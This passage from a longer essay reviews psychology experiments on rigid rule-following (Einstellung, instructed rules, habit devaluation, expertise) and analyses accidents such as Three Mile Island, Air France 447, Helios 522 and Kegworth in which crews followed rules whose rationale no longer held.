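Eye movements provide some evidence that attention matters as well. In the experiment described in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), expert players again found the familiar mate and said they were searching for a faster one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first mate. In a later review, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), the same researchers argue that a first idea directs attention towards information that fits it, without players realising it. So a person can honestly report having looked for alternatives when they have done little to find them.

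Practising a better solution may only replace one fixed idea with another. Bilalić and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, in which ten of twelve chess players used a smothered mate and missed two shorter solutions. He then had half of them practise one of the shorter solutions and half the other. When they saw the original position again, both groups used the solution they had just practised and missed the other.

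Sheridan and Reingold tested how chess players respond when a familiar move is bad. They recruited 17 experts and 17 novices, who were unrated but active club players, and tracked their eyes as they chose a move in each of four positions. Each position appeared to offer a well-known checkmate in one corner of the board, but Black's defenders prevented it. In one position the familiar move was still useful, though not the best. In the other three it was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position.

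When the familiar move was only second best, eight experts and eight novices chose it and kept looking at that corner of the board throughout. The other nine experts gradually looked away and found the best move. When the familiar move was a blunder, both groups considered it and then moved on, with no expert and only a minority of novices choosing it.

Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar move was a blunder, players got feedback that it would not work, which gave them a reason to search again. The Einstellung effect may therefore mostly lead skilled people to accept good solutions when better ones exist, rather than to do something disastrous out of habit. However, the evidence comes from only one second-best position, and players always saw it before the three blunders, so they may have become warier by then. Two of the eight experts who chose the second-best move also believed,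 wrongly, that it led to checkmate. They had trusted a pattern whose rationale had failed, though the move was still useful.

Chess players can see the whole board and work out the consequences of a move before making it. The experts rejected the blunders because they could see that the moves would fail. These experiments did not test decisions made with part of the board hidden.

### Rules from someone else

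Operators get many of their rules from procedures and instructors, so experiments on instructed rules ought to be especially relevant. *The rule-based insensitivity effect* (Kissi, Harte and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical one. A screen shows a sample such as TTT above three options: TT%, T%% and %%%. At first, people earn points for choosing the option most like the sample. The experimenter tells one group this and leaves the other to discover it by trial and error. Partway through, the experimenter switches the points to the option *least* like the sample without telling either group. If the instructed group keeps choosing TT% for longer, the experimenter concludes that the instruction has made them less sensitive to the change.

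In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, and hears only whether each choice was right. After a run of correct choices, the tester changes the rule without saying so and counts how often the person goes on sorting by the old one. The results show exactly which rule the person is still following, which is rarely clear outside the laboratory. They don't show whether the person failed to notice the change, or noticed it but was unable to stop using the old rule.

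Kissi and colleagues searched for experiments on instructed rules that had become inaccurate. They screened 1,464 records and found 21 studies that met their criteria. Twenty of these bore on whether instructions make ordinary adults stick to the old behaviour after the change, but only 11 compared them with an uninstructed group. In all 11, the instructed participants stuck to it more. Across the six studies that reported enough data, with 377 participants, the average difference was 0.76 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

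Kissi and colleagues nevertheless call the evidence preliminary. None of the 11 studies checked whether the uninstructed participants had made up their own rules, as people usually do. If they had, the experiments compared people following an experimenter's rule with people following their own, and so cannot isolate the effect of following a rule. It is also suspicious that all 11 studies had positive results, because journals prefer to publish such results.

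The reviewers also used a generous standard for insensitivity. They counted people as following the old rule if they did so on at least a few trials after the change, and as following the new one only if they always did. An ideal reasoner would need a few failures to notice an unannounced change, so it could easily count as insensitive. Someone who heard the rule from the experimenter also has better evidence for it than someone who worked it out from scattered points, and should take longer to give it up. Instructions may still make people rigid, but these studies did not compare the number of failures people needed with the number an ideal reasoner would need, as in the caretaker's calculation, and an experiment would have to do that to show it.

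Some of the persistence may be obedience. Kissi and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that people are less likely to keep following an inaccurate rule when the experimenter is out of the room, or when following it loses them more than it gains. A student who thinks "she told me to pick the matching one" may have noticed the change. This resembles the deference that Schauer defends more than a failure to learn.

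### Working for unwanted food

Outcome devaluation is the most direct test of whether a practised action still depends on its purpose. In these experiments, rats with long training keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) adapted the design for people. Their 32 volunteers, who had fasted for at least six hours, lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons when abstract patterns appeared. One pattern and button earned M&Ms and another earned corn chips. A reward became available every ten seconds on average, however fast the person pressed. Half the volunteers trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the rest did four sessions a day for three days.

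Each volunteer then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute test. The buttons no longer delivered anything, so any drop in pressing for the eaten food had to come from what volunteers already knew, rather than from earning food they didn't want during the test. The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten. The three-day group pressed about equally for both, although they too had rated the eaten food as much less pleasant.

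This looks like the rat result, and for years it was the only published demonstration that long training has this effect in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five experiments in which long training did not have this effect. Two were independent attempts to repeat Tricomi and colleagues' experiment, two used unpleasant outcomes, and the fifth used a task in which people had to stop responding for rewards that had lost their value.

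In one of the unpleasant versions, 74 students pressed foot pedals to prevent electric shocks to their wrists. Some had six practice trials and others 99. The experimenters then disconnected the wires from one wrist, told the students that it would receive no more shocks, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. Extra practice did not make them more likely to press it. Small samples probably don't explain the five failures, since de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 people per group and Tricomi and colleagues had about 16.

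*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that experimenters can mistake purposeful actions for habits when they have not removed enough of the outcome's value. A student who isn't sure that the wires are dead has a good reason to press the pedal, and a volunteer who is tired of corn chips now may want some later. Pressing also takes almost no effort. These reasons to keep pressing could explain why some people persist after very little practice, and might hide any additional effect of repetition.

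Patients with compulsive disorders often do badly on these tests. De Wit and colleagues suspect that these patients have trouble with planning rather than unusually strong habits, which fits the earlier evidence that planning protects people against forming habits.

The failures mean that the results of the rat experiments can't simply be applied to people, and that more repetition is not a safe explanation for why an experienced person kept doing the wrong thing. They do not show that people lack habits, because even the longest training in Tricomi and colleagues' experiment totaled about an hour and a half of button-pressing, whereas a pilot or plant operator may repeat an action for decades.

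### Are experts more rigid?

More skilled chess players were less prone to the Einstellung effect, at least within the range of skill that Bilalić and colleagues tested. They attribute this to Grand Masters' larger stock of patterns. Grand Masters also knew the unfamiliar mate less well than the familiar one, but well enough for it to come to mind during a few seconds of double-checking. On this view, people can overcome a strong rule by gaining more knowledge.

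Other research seems to show the opposite. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment in which Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge. Experts still played better than novices, but deep changes to the structure of the game gave them more trouble. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) summarises three tax experiments in which new rules interfered with experienced practitioners' reasoning and reduced their performance, while students learned the rules quickly and improved.

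Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert. This is a fair defence of expertise, but it doesn't help an operator whose plant has just been refitted. That operator also faces new rules, while working in the same place and still remembering the old ones. The two sets of results are compatible if expertise helps people find a better option while the rules stay the same but slows them down when the rules change.

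To get a licence, London taxi drivers must learn the layout of more than 25,000 streets, often over four years. Woollett and Maguire (2010), in *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, showed 20 drivers and 18 other men a film of two overlapping routes through an Irish town that none of them knew. The drivers' skill carried over to the new town, although their knowledge of London was no use there. After four viewings, they were better at putting landmarks in the order a traveller would pass them, and they drew better maps, with an average of 9.1 of the 16 road segments against 5.4 for the others.

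The drivers then saw routes through a part of London supposedly rebuilt after many buildings collapsed. About half of what they saw was the real London, and the rest was photographs of Bath. They drew 34 percent of the new road segments, compared with 57 percent in the Irish town. On average they included only one of the three main junctions where the old streets met the new. "I couldn't link the old with the new," one driver said. Several compared it to the opening of the Canary Wharf district, which had taken them a long time to learn.

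The London test had no control group, because nobody else knew the city well enough to take it. The drivers did worse there than in the Irish town, but other people might have done no better. Woollett and Maguire also used film for one place and still photographs for the other, though they doubt that this mattered much. The experiment measured how well drivers remembered a changed layout, not whether they would have turned into a street that was no longer there.

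The number of years a driver had worked, from six months to 25 years, was not related to any of the scores, although a study of only 20 drivers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. If repetition alone made people rigid, the most experienced drivers should have had the most trouble with the rebuilt streets, but they showed no sign of it. The difficulty seems to come from having to fit new information into detailed existing knowledge, which even a recently qualified driver has. Woollett and Maguire point out that drivers regularly cope with roadworks and new one-way systems, probably because these changes arrive gradually and the drivers travel the altered routes repeatedly.

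Trinh argues that experts sometimes can change but are unwilling to, because their reputation depends on appearing confident and consistent. The idea is plausible, though the supporting data come from a small sample of healthcare professionals. None of the laboratory tasks could have tested it, because a volunteer who abandons a rule such as B − A − 2C does not have to admit anything to colleagues.

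Experience probably makes people less rigid when the familiar rule is one of several options they know, and more rigid when someone has changed the system they learned. Trained operators face both situations. The second is more worrying because their experience protects them less and may even be a disadvantage.

### From students to operators

The percentages from these experiments should not be used as estimates for a control room. Luchins's 64 percent describes people with a few minutes' practice at a puzzle, no training in its exceptions and nothing to lose by giving up. Operators have instruments, colleagues and written procedures, which could make persistence more or less likely. Even among students, the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014), 60 students attempted anagrams with a familiar three-letter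 word in the middle. The word raised the average time to a correct answer from 13.4 to 15.3 seconds but did not significantly reduce the number solved.

The tendency of a first idea to hold attention is more likely to apply to operators, because it appears in both novices and people with years of training. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that it may also contribute to a known problem in radiology, where finding one abnormality on an image can cause an expert to miss a second. The causes of that problem are still disputed.

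The laboratory tasks provide little evidence about masked indications. The numbers on the jars were correct, and the chess players saw the true positions of the pieces. In the reversal tasks, participants stopped earning points as soon as the rule stopped working. The devaluation tests withheld feedback, but the volunteers already knew which food they no longer wanted. Sheridan and Reingold's experts dropped a familiar move when they could see that it would fail, but there is no reason to expect the same of someone whose instruments show a familiar rule succeeding.

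One chess result applies directly to the study of accidents. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 other experts and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts predicted that 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find it, but the actual figures were 18 percent and zero. One expert said "No Master would miss" it. People who read an accident report already know which reading was false and which valve was open, so they are likely to overestimate how easily the operators could have noticed.

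## Accident report: the rule against a full pressurizer at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the crew of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cut off most of its emergency cooling water because of a rule against letting a tank called the pressurizer fill up. The reactor was losing water through a stuck valve, and over the next few hours the core overheated and partly melted. Investigators questioned the operators at length, so this is a rare case with a record of which rule a crew was following and why. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by US congressional auditors, reviewed eight investigations.

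### Why the pressurizer should not fill

A pressurised-water reactor heats water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it liquid. In the unit that failed, the normal pressure was about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi). Water at that pressure boils at nearly 650°F, and it left the core at roughly 600°F. In the steam generators, it boiled a separate supply of water, and the steam drove the turbine.

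The pressurizer is a tall tank connected to the loop, with water in the lower part and a bubble of steam above it. The steam works as a cushion. When the water in the loop warms and expands, some of it rises into the tank and compresses the steam, and when the loop cools, water flows back out. Operators can raise the pressure by heating the water in the tank to make more steam, or lower it by spraying in cooler water to condense some of the steam.

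If the tank fills completely, the system has "gone solid". Water hardly compresses, so slight warming or a little extra water from a pump then raises the pressure sharply. The operators lose their means of controlling pressure, and the system has no room for a surge. The pressure may also force open the safety valves, which might then stick open and let the coolant escape. Engineers call such a leak a loss-of-coolant accident, and it could uncover the core.

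The plant's written limits for the pressurizer's water level were 45 to 385 inches. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, trainers in the 1970s drilled operators not to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, and the training simulator stopped if they did.

Operators also used the pressurizer's water level to judge how much water the whole system held, since they had no gauge for the depth of water around the core. This normally works, because when the pressurizer is the only place with steam in it, a good level there means the rest of the loop is full.

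### The morning of 28 March

Just after 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97 percent power, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The loop could no longer lose its heat, so its water expanded into the pressurizer and the pressure climbed to 2,255 psi. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to let out steam. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produced about 6 percent of the earlier heat.

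Up to this point the plant had worked as designed. Thirteen seconds in, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi and the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, found that the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The light was a masked indication, like the shop's frozen stock file, except that it was working as designed.

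The level in the pressurizer fell briefly as the water cooled, and the operators started a pump to add more. After 48 seconds the level was rising again, because the pump was adding water faster than it was escaping through the valve. Then the steam generators boiled dry. Their emergency pumps had started, but two closed valves blocked the water, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed. With nothing to cool it, the water in the loop heated up and expanded, which pushed the level even higher.

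After two minutes, the pressure had dropped far enough to start the high pressure injection system, which pumped in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer kept rising. About four and a half minutes into the accident, Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one injection pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising level had made him think the injection was excessive and that they were "soon going to have a solid system".

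A minute later, the water in the loop began to boil. The open valve had let the pressure fall below about 1,540 psi, the point at which water at 600°F boils. Steam takes up much more room than the water it comes from, so bubbles forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level there rose even though the system was losing water. To the crew, there still seemed to be too much water, and they began draining some through another pipe.

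The level gauge correctly showed that the pressurizer was filling up, but the operators assumed that a full pressurizer meant the whole system was full of water. That was no longer true once there was steam elsewhere in the loop.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water escaped through the relief valve and the drainage pipe, more than a third of what the system could hold. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, while the pumps were adding less than 100. At their original rate of 1,000 gallons a minute, the pumps would have added water about three times as fast as it was lost. The President's Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had not cut back the injection. It estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods.

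### What had happened to the reasons

The usual reasons for avoiding a solid system did not apply in the normal way that morning. The rule protected against a sudden rise in pressure, but the pressure was falling. It also protected the safety valves, since one could stick open and start a leak, but a valve at the top of the same tank had already stuck open. The crew cut the injection to prevent a possible leak, and so lost water they needed to replace what was already escaping.

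Going solid would still have been a nuisance and might have damaged equipment, but the crew could have recovered from that far more easily than from an uncovered core. Realising that the reactor might be short of water would have been enough reason to set the rule aside, even though some of the reasons for it still applied.

The accident closely fits James Reason's description of a strong-but-wrong rule. Frederick's testimony also makes a slip unlikely, because he reported a judgement about the level rather than a lapse of attention. He testified after the event, when he had good reason to want a sensible explanation for his actions, but the other men in the control room described the same worry about going solid.

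### Signs of a leak

In the next two hours, the crew received several signs that the system was leaking.

| Time | Sign | What the crew made of it | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first minutes | High temperature on the relief valve's drain pipe | Leftover heat and a known minor leak | The valve was open |
| 4:11 | Alarm for high water in the sump of the reactor building | Source unknown; they later switched off the sump pumps | Water from the valve had overflowed its tank |
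| 4:20 | Neutron count above normal | They did not recognise its meaning | Steam was pushing water out of the core |
| Shortly after 5:00 | Violent shaking of the main coolant pumps | A danger to the pumps and pipes | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

The table makes the answer look more obvious than it was, because it leaves out everything else the crew had to deal with. According to the President's Commission, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind, and some of the relevant instruments were on the back of the control panel. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Craig Faust, the other control room operator, said afterwards. The chess experts overestimated how many players would find the shorter mate even though the experts had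 only one board to consider.

The drain pipe temperatures are the strongest evidence against the view that the crew simply followed rules too closely. One emergency procedure gave a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open. Another instructed operators to close a backup valve, the block valve, at 130°F. But the relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was usually hot. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had seen about 198°F in the logs and could remember readings just over 200°F. When the pipe reached about 230°F that morning, as he recalled, he assumed it was still cooling after the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperature went as high as 285°F.

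The crew was wrong both to follow the rule about the pressurizer and to disregard the one about the pipe. Both times, they did what had worked on ordinary days. Telling them to trust procedures more in general would have helped with the pipe but made the pressurizer problem worse, and telling them to trust procedures less would have done the reverse.

When the main coolant pumps began to shake, the operators followed another rule from their training and shut them off. Two pumps were off by 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later. This protected the pumps, but it also stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

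The crew shut the block valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. It isn't clear whose idea this was. The manufacturer's representative remembered asking about the valve on a conference call. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If the supervisor did suggest it, the idea came from someone who had not spent two hours working from the original explanation. The crew did not restore full injection for almost another hour, and nobody has given a good reason for the delay.

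### What the training contained

Operators testified that they knew an emergency could justify setting the level limits aside, but their training had given no example of this and they had never seen one. This is one of the conditions in which Reason expected people to misapply good rules.

They could not have learned the exception on the simulator. An instructor said its programmers had not made it able to simulate a solid pressurizer, one completely full of water, which fits Devanney's account that the simulator just stopped. Devanney adds that level and pressure always moved in the same direction on the simulator because it was programmed that way. An operator could therefore practise for years without seeing a high level and low pressure together. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, had never seen the two diverge at the plant either, and testified that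 they "have always performed consistently."

The simulator reflected what its makers expected, and Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor and helped to train the crew, had not predicted a high level with low pressure in its analyses. In a large pipe break, the accident that most concerned engineers at the time, level and pressure both fall. But a leak at the top of the pressurizer lets out the steam cushion, and water from the rest of the loop rises to take its place, so the level rises while pressure falls.

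The President's Commission criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American reactor regulator, for concentrating on large breaks. A major 1974 reactor safety study had already found that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. On that study's figures, American reactors had run long enough by 1979 that an accident like this one was to be expected.

The written procedures did not fill the gap. The procedure for a stuck-open relief valve omitted the fact that the reactor would lose coolant unless operators closed the block valve, so an operator could have read the instruction without learning why it was urgent.

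### The same event at Davis-Besse

Another crew had faced almost the same situation 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost the water supply to a steam generator. The relief valve opened and stuck open, pressure fell, and the pressurizer level rose. The operators interfered with the high pressure injection, apparently because they relied on the pressurizer level.

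They were luckier than the crew at Three Mile Island. Their reactor was at only 9 percent power, so it had less heat to remove, and they shut the block valve after about 20 minutes. The core was not damaged. The incident was a nearly ideal warning to the manufacturer that its training might be unsound, since the mistake had happened at an operating plant and done no serious harm.

Some engineers at the company understood this. Joseph Kelly wrote a memorandum asking whether operators needed better guidance about injection. Bert Dunn followed with another in February 1978. The President's Commission later quoted his warning that if the same thing had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

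Dunn also proposed a new rule. Operators should stop high pressure injection in only two circumstances:

- The separate low pressure injection system had been delivering water at a higher rate than the high pressure system could, and had done so steadily for ten minutes.
- Pressure had recovered to its normal value, and the water leaving the core was no hotter than normal.

Neither condition depends on the level in the pressurizer. At Three Mile Island, neither was met when Frederick cut the flow, so a crew trained on Dunn's rule should have left the pumps running, even without knowing that a valve was open or that the water was about to boil. In this respect the proposal resembled the symptom-based procedures that the industry adopted after the accident.

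Neither that warning nor the others the President's Commission listed led to any change in training before March 1979. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, worked out how the pressurizer's water level could rise as pressure fell. His analysis reached the manufacturer, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on safety, but none of them alerted the utilities. GAO found that the NRC had known about many of the plant's deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

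This failure differs from the one in the control room because the manufacturer and the regulator had a documented case and more than a year to act on it. Frederick had a few minutes, a hundred alarms and no experience of the rule going wrong. In the earlier boiler example, the caretaker saw the failed resets and could call the engineer. Here, the organisations that had seen the rule fail did not have to use it, and the operators never heard about the failure.

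### Changes to indicators and procedures

After the accident, plant owners gave operators a better way to tell whether the relief valve had closed. The NRC's *Issue 125* describes an acoustic monitor, now installed at pressurized-water reactors in the United States, that detects flow in the pipe downstream of the valve. The monitor provides evidence of what the valve is doing without relying on the signal to close it. This addresses the misleading valve indication, but an operator could still misinterpret the pressurizer level and act on that mistake.

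The utility that ran Three Mile Island also added a statement of purpose at the start of some of its procedures. This is consistent with the argument for telling people the reasons behind their rules, but it is not evidence that the change worked, and the accident gives some reason to doubt that it would be enough.

Frederick already knew the rule's purpose and could say that he cut the injection to avoid a solid system. Explaining that the level limits preserve control of pressure might only have reinforced his decision. He needed to be told that the equipment he was turning down was there to keep the core covered, and that this mattered more. A statement of a rule's purpose is most likely to help if it includes which other purposes take priority.

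### Operator error or faulty training?

The President's Commission found that operating staff had made improper decisions and turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident. It also found that their training was deficient, that some key procedures were inadequate and that the control room was badly designed for an emergency. Most of the investigations GAO reviewed likewise blamed a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures. Even if correct, such a list doesn't show how much of the blame belongs to the operators.

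Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the Three Mile Island crew deserves very little of the blame. He accepts that leaving the injection on would have prevented the accident. But he says that their training had told them to reduce it "for the symptoms they saw", and that tunnel vision and poor procedures made matters worse. He also believes that investigators understood this at the time and chose not to pursue it.

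Derivan has a stake in the answer because he is defending a decision much like the one made on his own shift, but he also knows better than most what the training was like. The strongest evidence for his view is that two crews, at different plants run by different companies, saw the same readings and did the same thing. That would be an odd coincidence if the main cause were carelessness or poor judgement. Shared training from the same manufacturer is a simpler explanation.

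Derivan's claim about the investigators is harder to accept. The President's Commission wrote that operators "were conditioned to maintain the specified water level", and it described the warnings that the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded. It still called the crew's actions "improper", and Derivan can fairly object that this word suggests they departed from what they had learned. In Reason's terms, though, the crew misapplied a good rule, regardless of who was to blame.

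Training explains the decision at four and a half minutes much better than it explains the following two hours. A written procedure called for closing the block valve if the drain pipe exceeded a certain temperature. The pipe was hotter than that, but the crew left the valve open. They had reasons for discounting the pipe's temperature, but the rule against going solid was not one of them. The operators at Davis-Besse made the same first mistake but shut the block valve after 20 minutes.

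## Accident reports: aviation and Chernobyl

Investigators could interview the operators after Three Mile Island, but when a crew has died, they must infer which rule people were following from recordings, instrument data and wreckage. Four airline accidents and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster all look like cases of people following a rule after the reason for it no longer held, but the official reports support that reading well for only some of them. In the others, startle, overload or missing information explains at least as much.

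### False airspeed readings

An airliner measures its speed with forward-facing tubes called pitot heads. The pressure in a tube is the pressure of the surrounding air plus the pressure from flying into it. The airspeed indicator subtracts the pressure of the surrounding air, which it gets from holes in the fuselage, and converts the difference into knots. Electric heaters keep ice out of the tubes.

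Northwest Airlines Flight 6231, a Boeing 727 with a crew of three and no passengers, left New York on 1 December 1974 with those heaters off. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), the second officer read the checklist out of order. The first officer, who had only 46 hours as a 727 first officer, may then have set two groups of switches the wrong way round.

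At about 16,000 feet, ice sealed the tubes and trapped the air inside. Assuming standard atmospheric pressures, the trapped air was at about 71 kilopascals and the outside air at 55, a difference of 16 kilopascals, which corresponds to the 305 knots the aircraft was then flying. At 24,000 feet the outside pressure is only 39 kilopascals, so the difference doubles to 32 and the indicator should read about 420 knots, whatever the real speed. The flight recorder showed 412 knots, but Boeing calculated that the actual airspeed was 165 knots.

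The crew followed the rule that a pilot should raise the nose when the aircraft is going too fast, because climbing uses up speed. But with the pitot tubes sealed, climbing raised the airspeed reading, which seemed to call for more climbing. They were soon climbing at more than 6,500 feet a minute. When a horn warned of excessive speed at 23,000 feet, the captain said, "Just pull her back, let her climb."

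Less than ten seconds later, the stick shaker began to vibrate the control column. It warns of a stall, when the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. An airliner can also shake when it flies too fast, because shock waves form on the wings. Pilots call this Mach buffet. "There's that Mach buffet," said the first officer, and the captain told him to pull up. The aircraft stalled at 24,800 feet and hit the ground 83 seconds after it began to fall.

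This is one of the clearest cases of persistence in these reports, because the recorder captured the crew's reasoning before anyone knew the outcome. The crew also had evidence against that reasoning. The stick shaker used a sensor that did not depend on the airspeed tubes. The attitude indicators, which show the angle of the nose to the horizon, were working and would have shown the nose about 25 degrees higher than in a normal climb. The NTSB concluded that no updraught could have kept the speed rising at that angle.

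The crew had some reason to trust the airspeed readings, since the captain's and first officer's indicators apparently agreed and used separate tubes. Comparing two instruments is normally a good check, but it fails when icing blocks both tubes. The crew also attributed the climb to the aircraft's light weight.

The pilots' behaviour after the stall is harder to interpret. The captain radioed that they were in a stall, yet they kept pulling back, which prevented a recovery. By then the nose was so low that the horizon had probably almost disappeared from the attitude indicators, and the forces of the spiral would have misled their sense of balance. Disorientation explains this better than a rule does.

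Ice can also make the reading fall, as it did in the NTSB's wind-tunnel tests when ice blocked the front of a tube but left its drain hole open. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the indicated speed fell sharply and the autopilot disconnected. The false readings lasted about a minute, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

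A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall was getting worse, because the computers used the wing's angle to the air to trigger the warning and rejected that measurement whenever the indicated speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose, the computers accepted the data again and the warning returned.

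People generally assume that if an alarm starts when they do something, they should stop doing it, because the alarm sounds when there is danger and stops when it has passed. At very low speeds on this aircraft, the opposite was true. In the stored-value formula, the feedback had the wrong sign, so a pilot who learned from it would have learned to keep the nose up.

The pilot had been pulling the nose up for more than a minute before the warning first stopped, which counts against this explanation. The BEA considered several others. He may have taken the noise and shaking for signs of excessive speed, as the Northwest crew did, and at one point he said he thought they were going very fast. Guidance bars on his display sometimes indicated that he should raise the nose. He may also have relied on the computers to prevent a stall, as they normally would have, without realising that this protection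 had switched off. The BEA also gave startle a major role. With so many possible explanations, the accident is weak evidence that he was following any particular rule.

Both crews could have set a known nose angle and engine power and held them, a simpler rule that did not depend on airspeed. Northwest's training stressed flying by attitude. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the crew did not call for it, and the copilots had never practised it at high altitude. The crews needed a rule whose cue still worked after the tubes had frozen, so these accidents are poor arguments against following rules in general.

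Knowing which instrument is right may not be enough to make a crew fly by it. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) describes a Boeing 757 that crashed in 1996 after one of its tubes became blocked. The crew received contradictory overspeed and stall warnings. They agreed that the back-up airspeed indicator was correct, but never flew the aircraft manually by it.

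### One horn with two meanings

The Boeing 737-300 used the same horn to warn crews on the ground that the aircraft was not set up correctly for take-off and to warn them in the air that the cabin pressure was too low. On 14 August 2005, Helios Airways Flight 522 left Cyprus for Athens and Prague with 121 people on board, and its pilots mistook the cabin pressure warning for the take-off warning.

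According to the Greek investigators' 2006 report, a cabin pressure control was still set to manual after overnight maintenance, and the crew missed this in their checks. The warning horn sounded as they climbed through about 12,000 feet. They disconnected the autopilot, pulled the throttles back and then pushed them forward again, which the investigators took to be a response to a take-off warning. About a minute and a half later, the captain radioed his company that he had a take-off configuration warning.

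The aircraft kept climbing, and the pilots made their last radio call less than eight minutes after the horn first sounded. They then lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew the aircraft to the Athens area, where it circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing everyone on board.

Checking the take-off settings when the horn sounded was a good rule on the runway. Its rationale no longer held once the plane left the ground, because the take-off warning cannot sound in flight. No instrument had given a false reading, and the crew obviously knew they were flying. This fits Reason's account, in which people default to the usual response for a familiar pattern, since pilots probably hear the horn far more often on the ground than in the air.

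Lack of oxygen is the main rival explanation, but it does not explain the first mistake well. The horn sounds when the cabin air is as thin as it is at 10,000 feet, where a healthy person can still think clearly. Lack of oxygen becomes a better explanation with each minute of the climb, and could easily account for the crew's failure to reconsider. The evidence for persistence is therefore good for the first minute or two and weak after that. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of the flight, so nobody knows what the pilots said when they heard the horn.

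### Beliefs from earlier aircraft

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing towards Belfast when a fan blade broke in its left engine. The aircraft shook, and the pilots smelled burning. They shut down the right engine, which was undamaged. The left engine lost most of its power as they came in to land, and the aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people on board.

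Both pilots survived, so the official British report, *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), could compare what they remembered with what the recorders showed.

A popular explanation is that the pilots relied on an outdated belief about the cabin's air supply. *Kegworth air crash, 1989*, a trade-press article in SHP Online, states that the right engine supplied the cabin on earlier models of the 737, so smoke in the cabin led the pilots to suspect that engine. The commander gave investigators a similar reason. On the 737-400, some of the cabin's air came from the left engine. If this account is right, Kegworth is a good example of a rule that lost its rationale when the equipment changed.

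Trimble doubted that the belief had much influence. The commander ordered the first officer to throttle back only 19 seconds after the vibration began. He had noticed fumes in the cockpit, but confirmed smoke in the cabin only after the shutdown. The cockpit's fresh air came mainly from the left engine, so a pilot reasoning correctly from the air supply would have had more reason to suspect that engine.

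Trimble thought it more likely that the commander had accepted the first officer's opinion. When the commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer replied, "It's the le... it's the right one." The first officer could not remember afterwards what he had seen on the instruments. The commander may have thought about the air supply at the time, or he may have come to believe later that this was his reason.

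There is better evidence that he had an outdated rule about the vibration gauges. He said he rarely looked at them because he thought they were unreliable. This was a reasonable view on older jets, whose gauges often picked up vibration from sources other than the engine's rotating parts, such as a rough runway. Operators removed the gauges from several types of aircraft, and some British airlines had permission to fly with them disconnected. The newer system on the 737-400 filtered out this unrelated vibration. The left engine's gauge reached its maximum within two seconds of the blade breaking and stayed there for about three minutes.

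The commander's training on the 737 did not draw attention to the improvement in these gauges, and he had never practised an emergency in which they helped to identify a fault. Boeing had issued a bulletin about high engine vibration ten months earlier, which implied but did not state that pilots should pay attention to the gauges.

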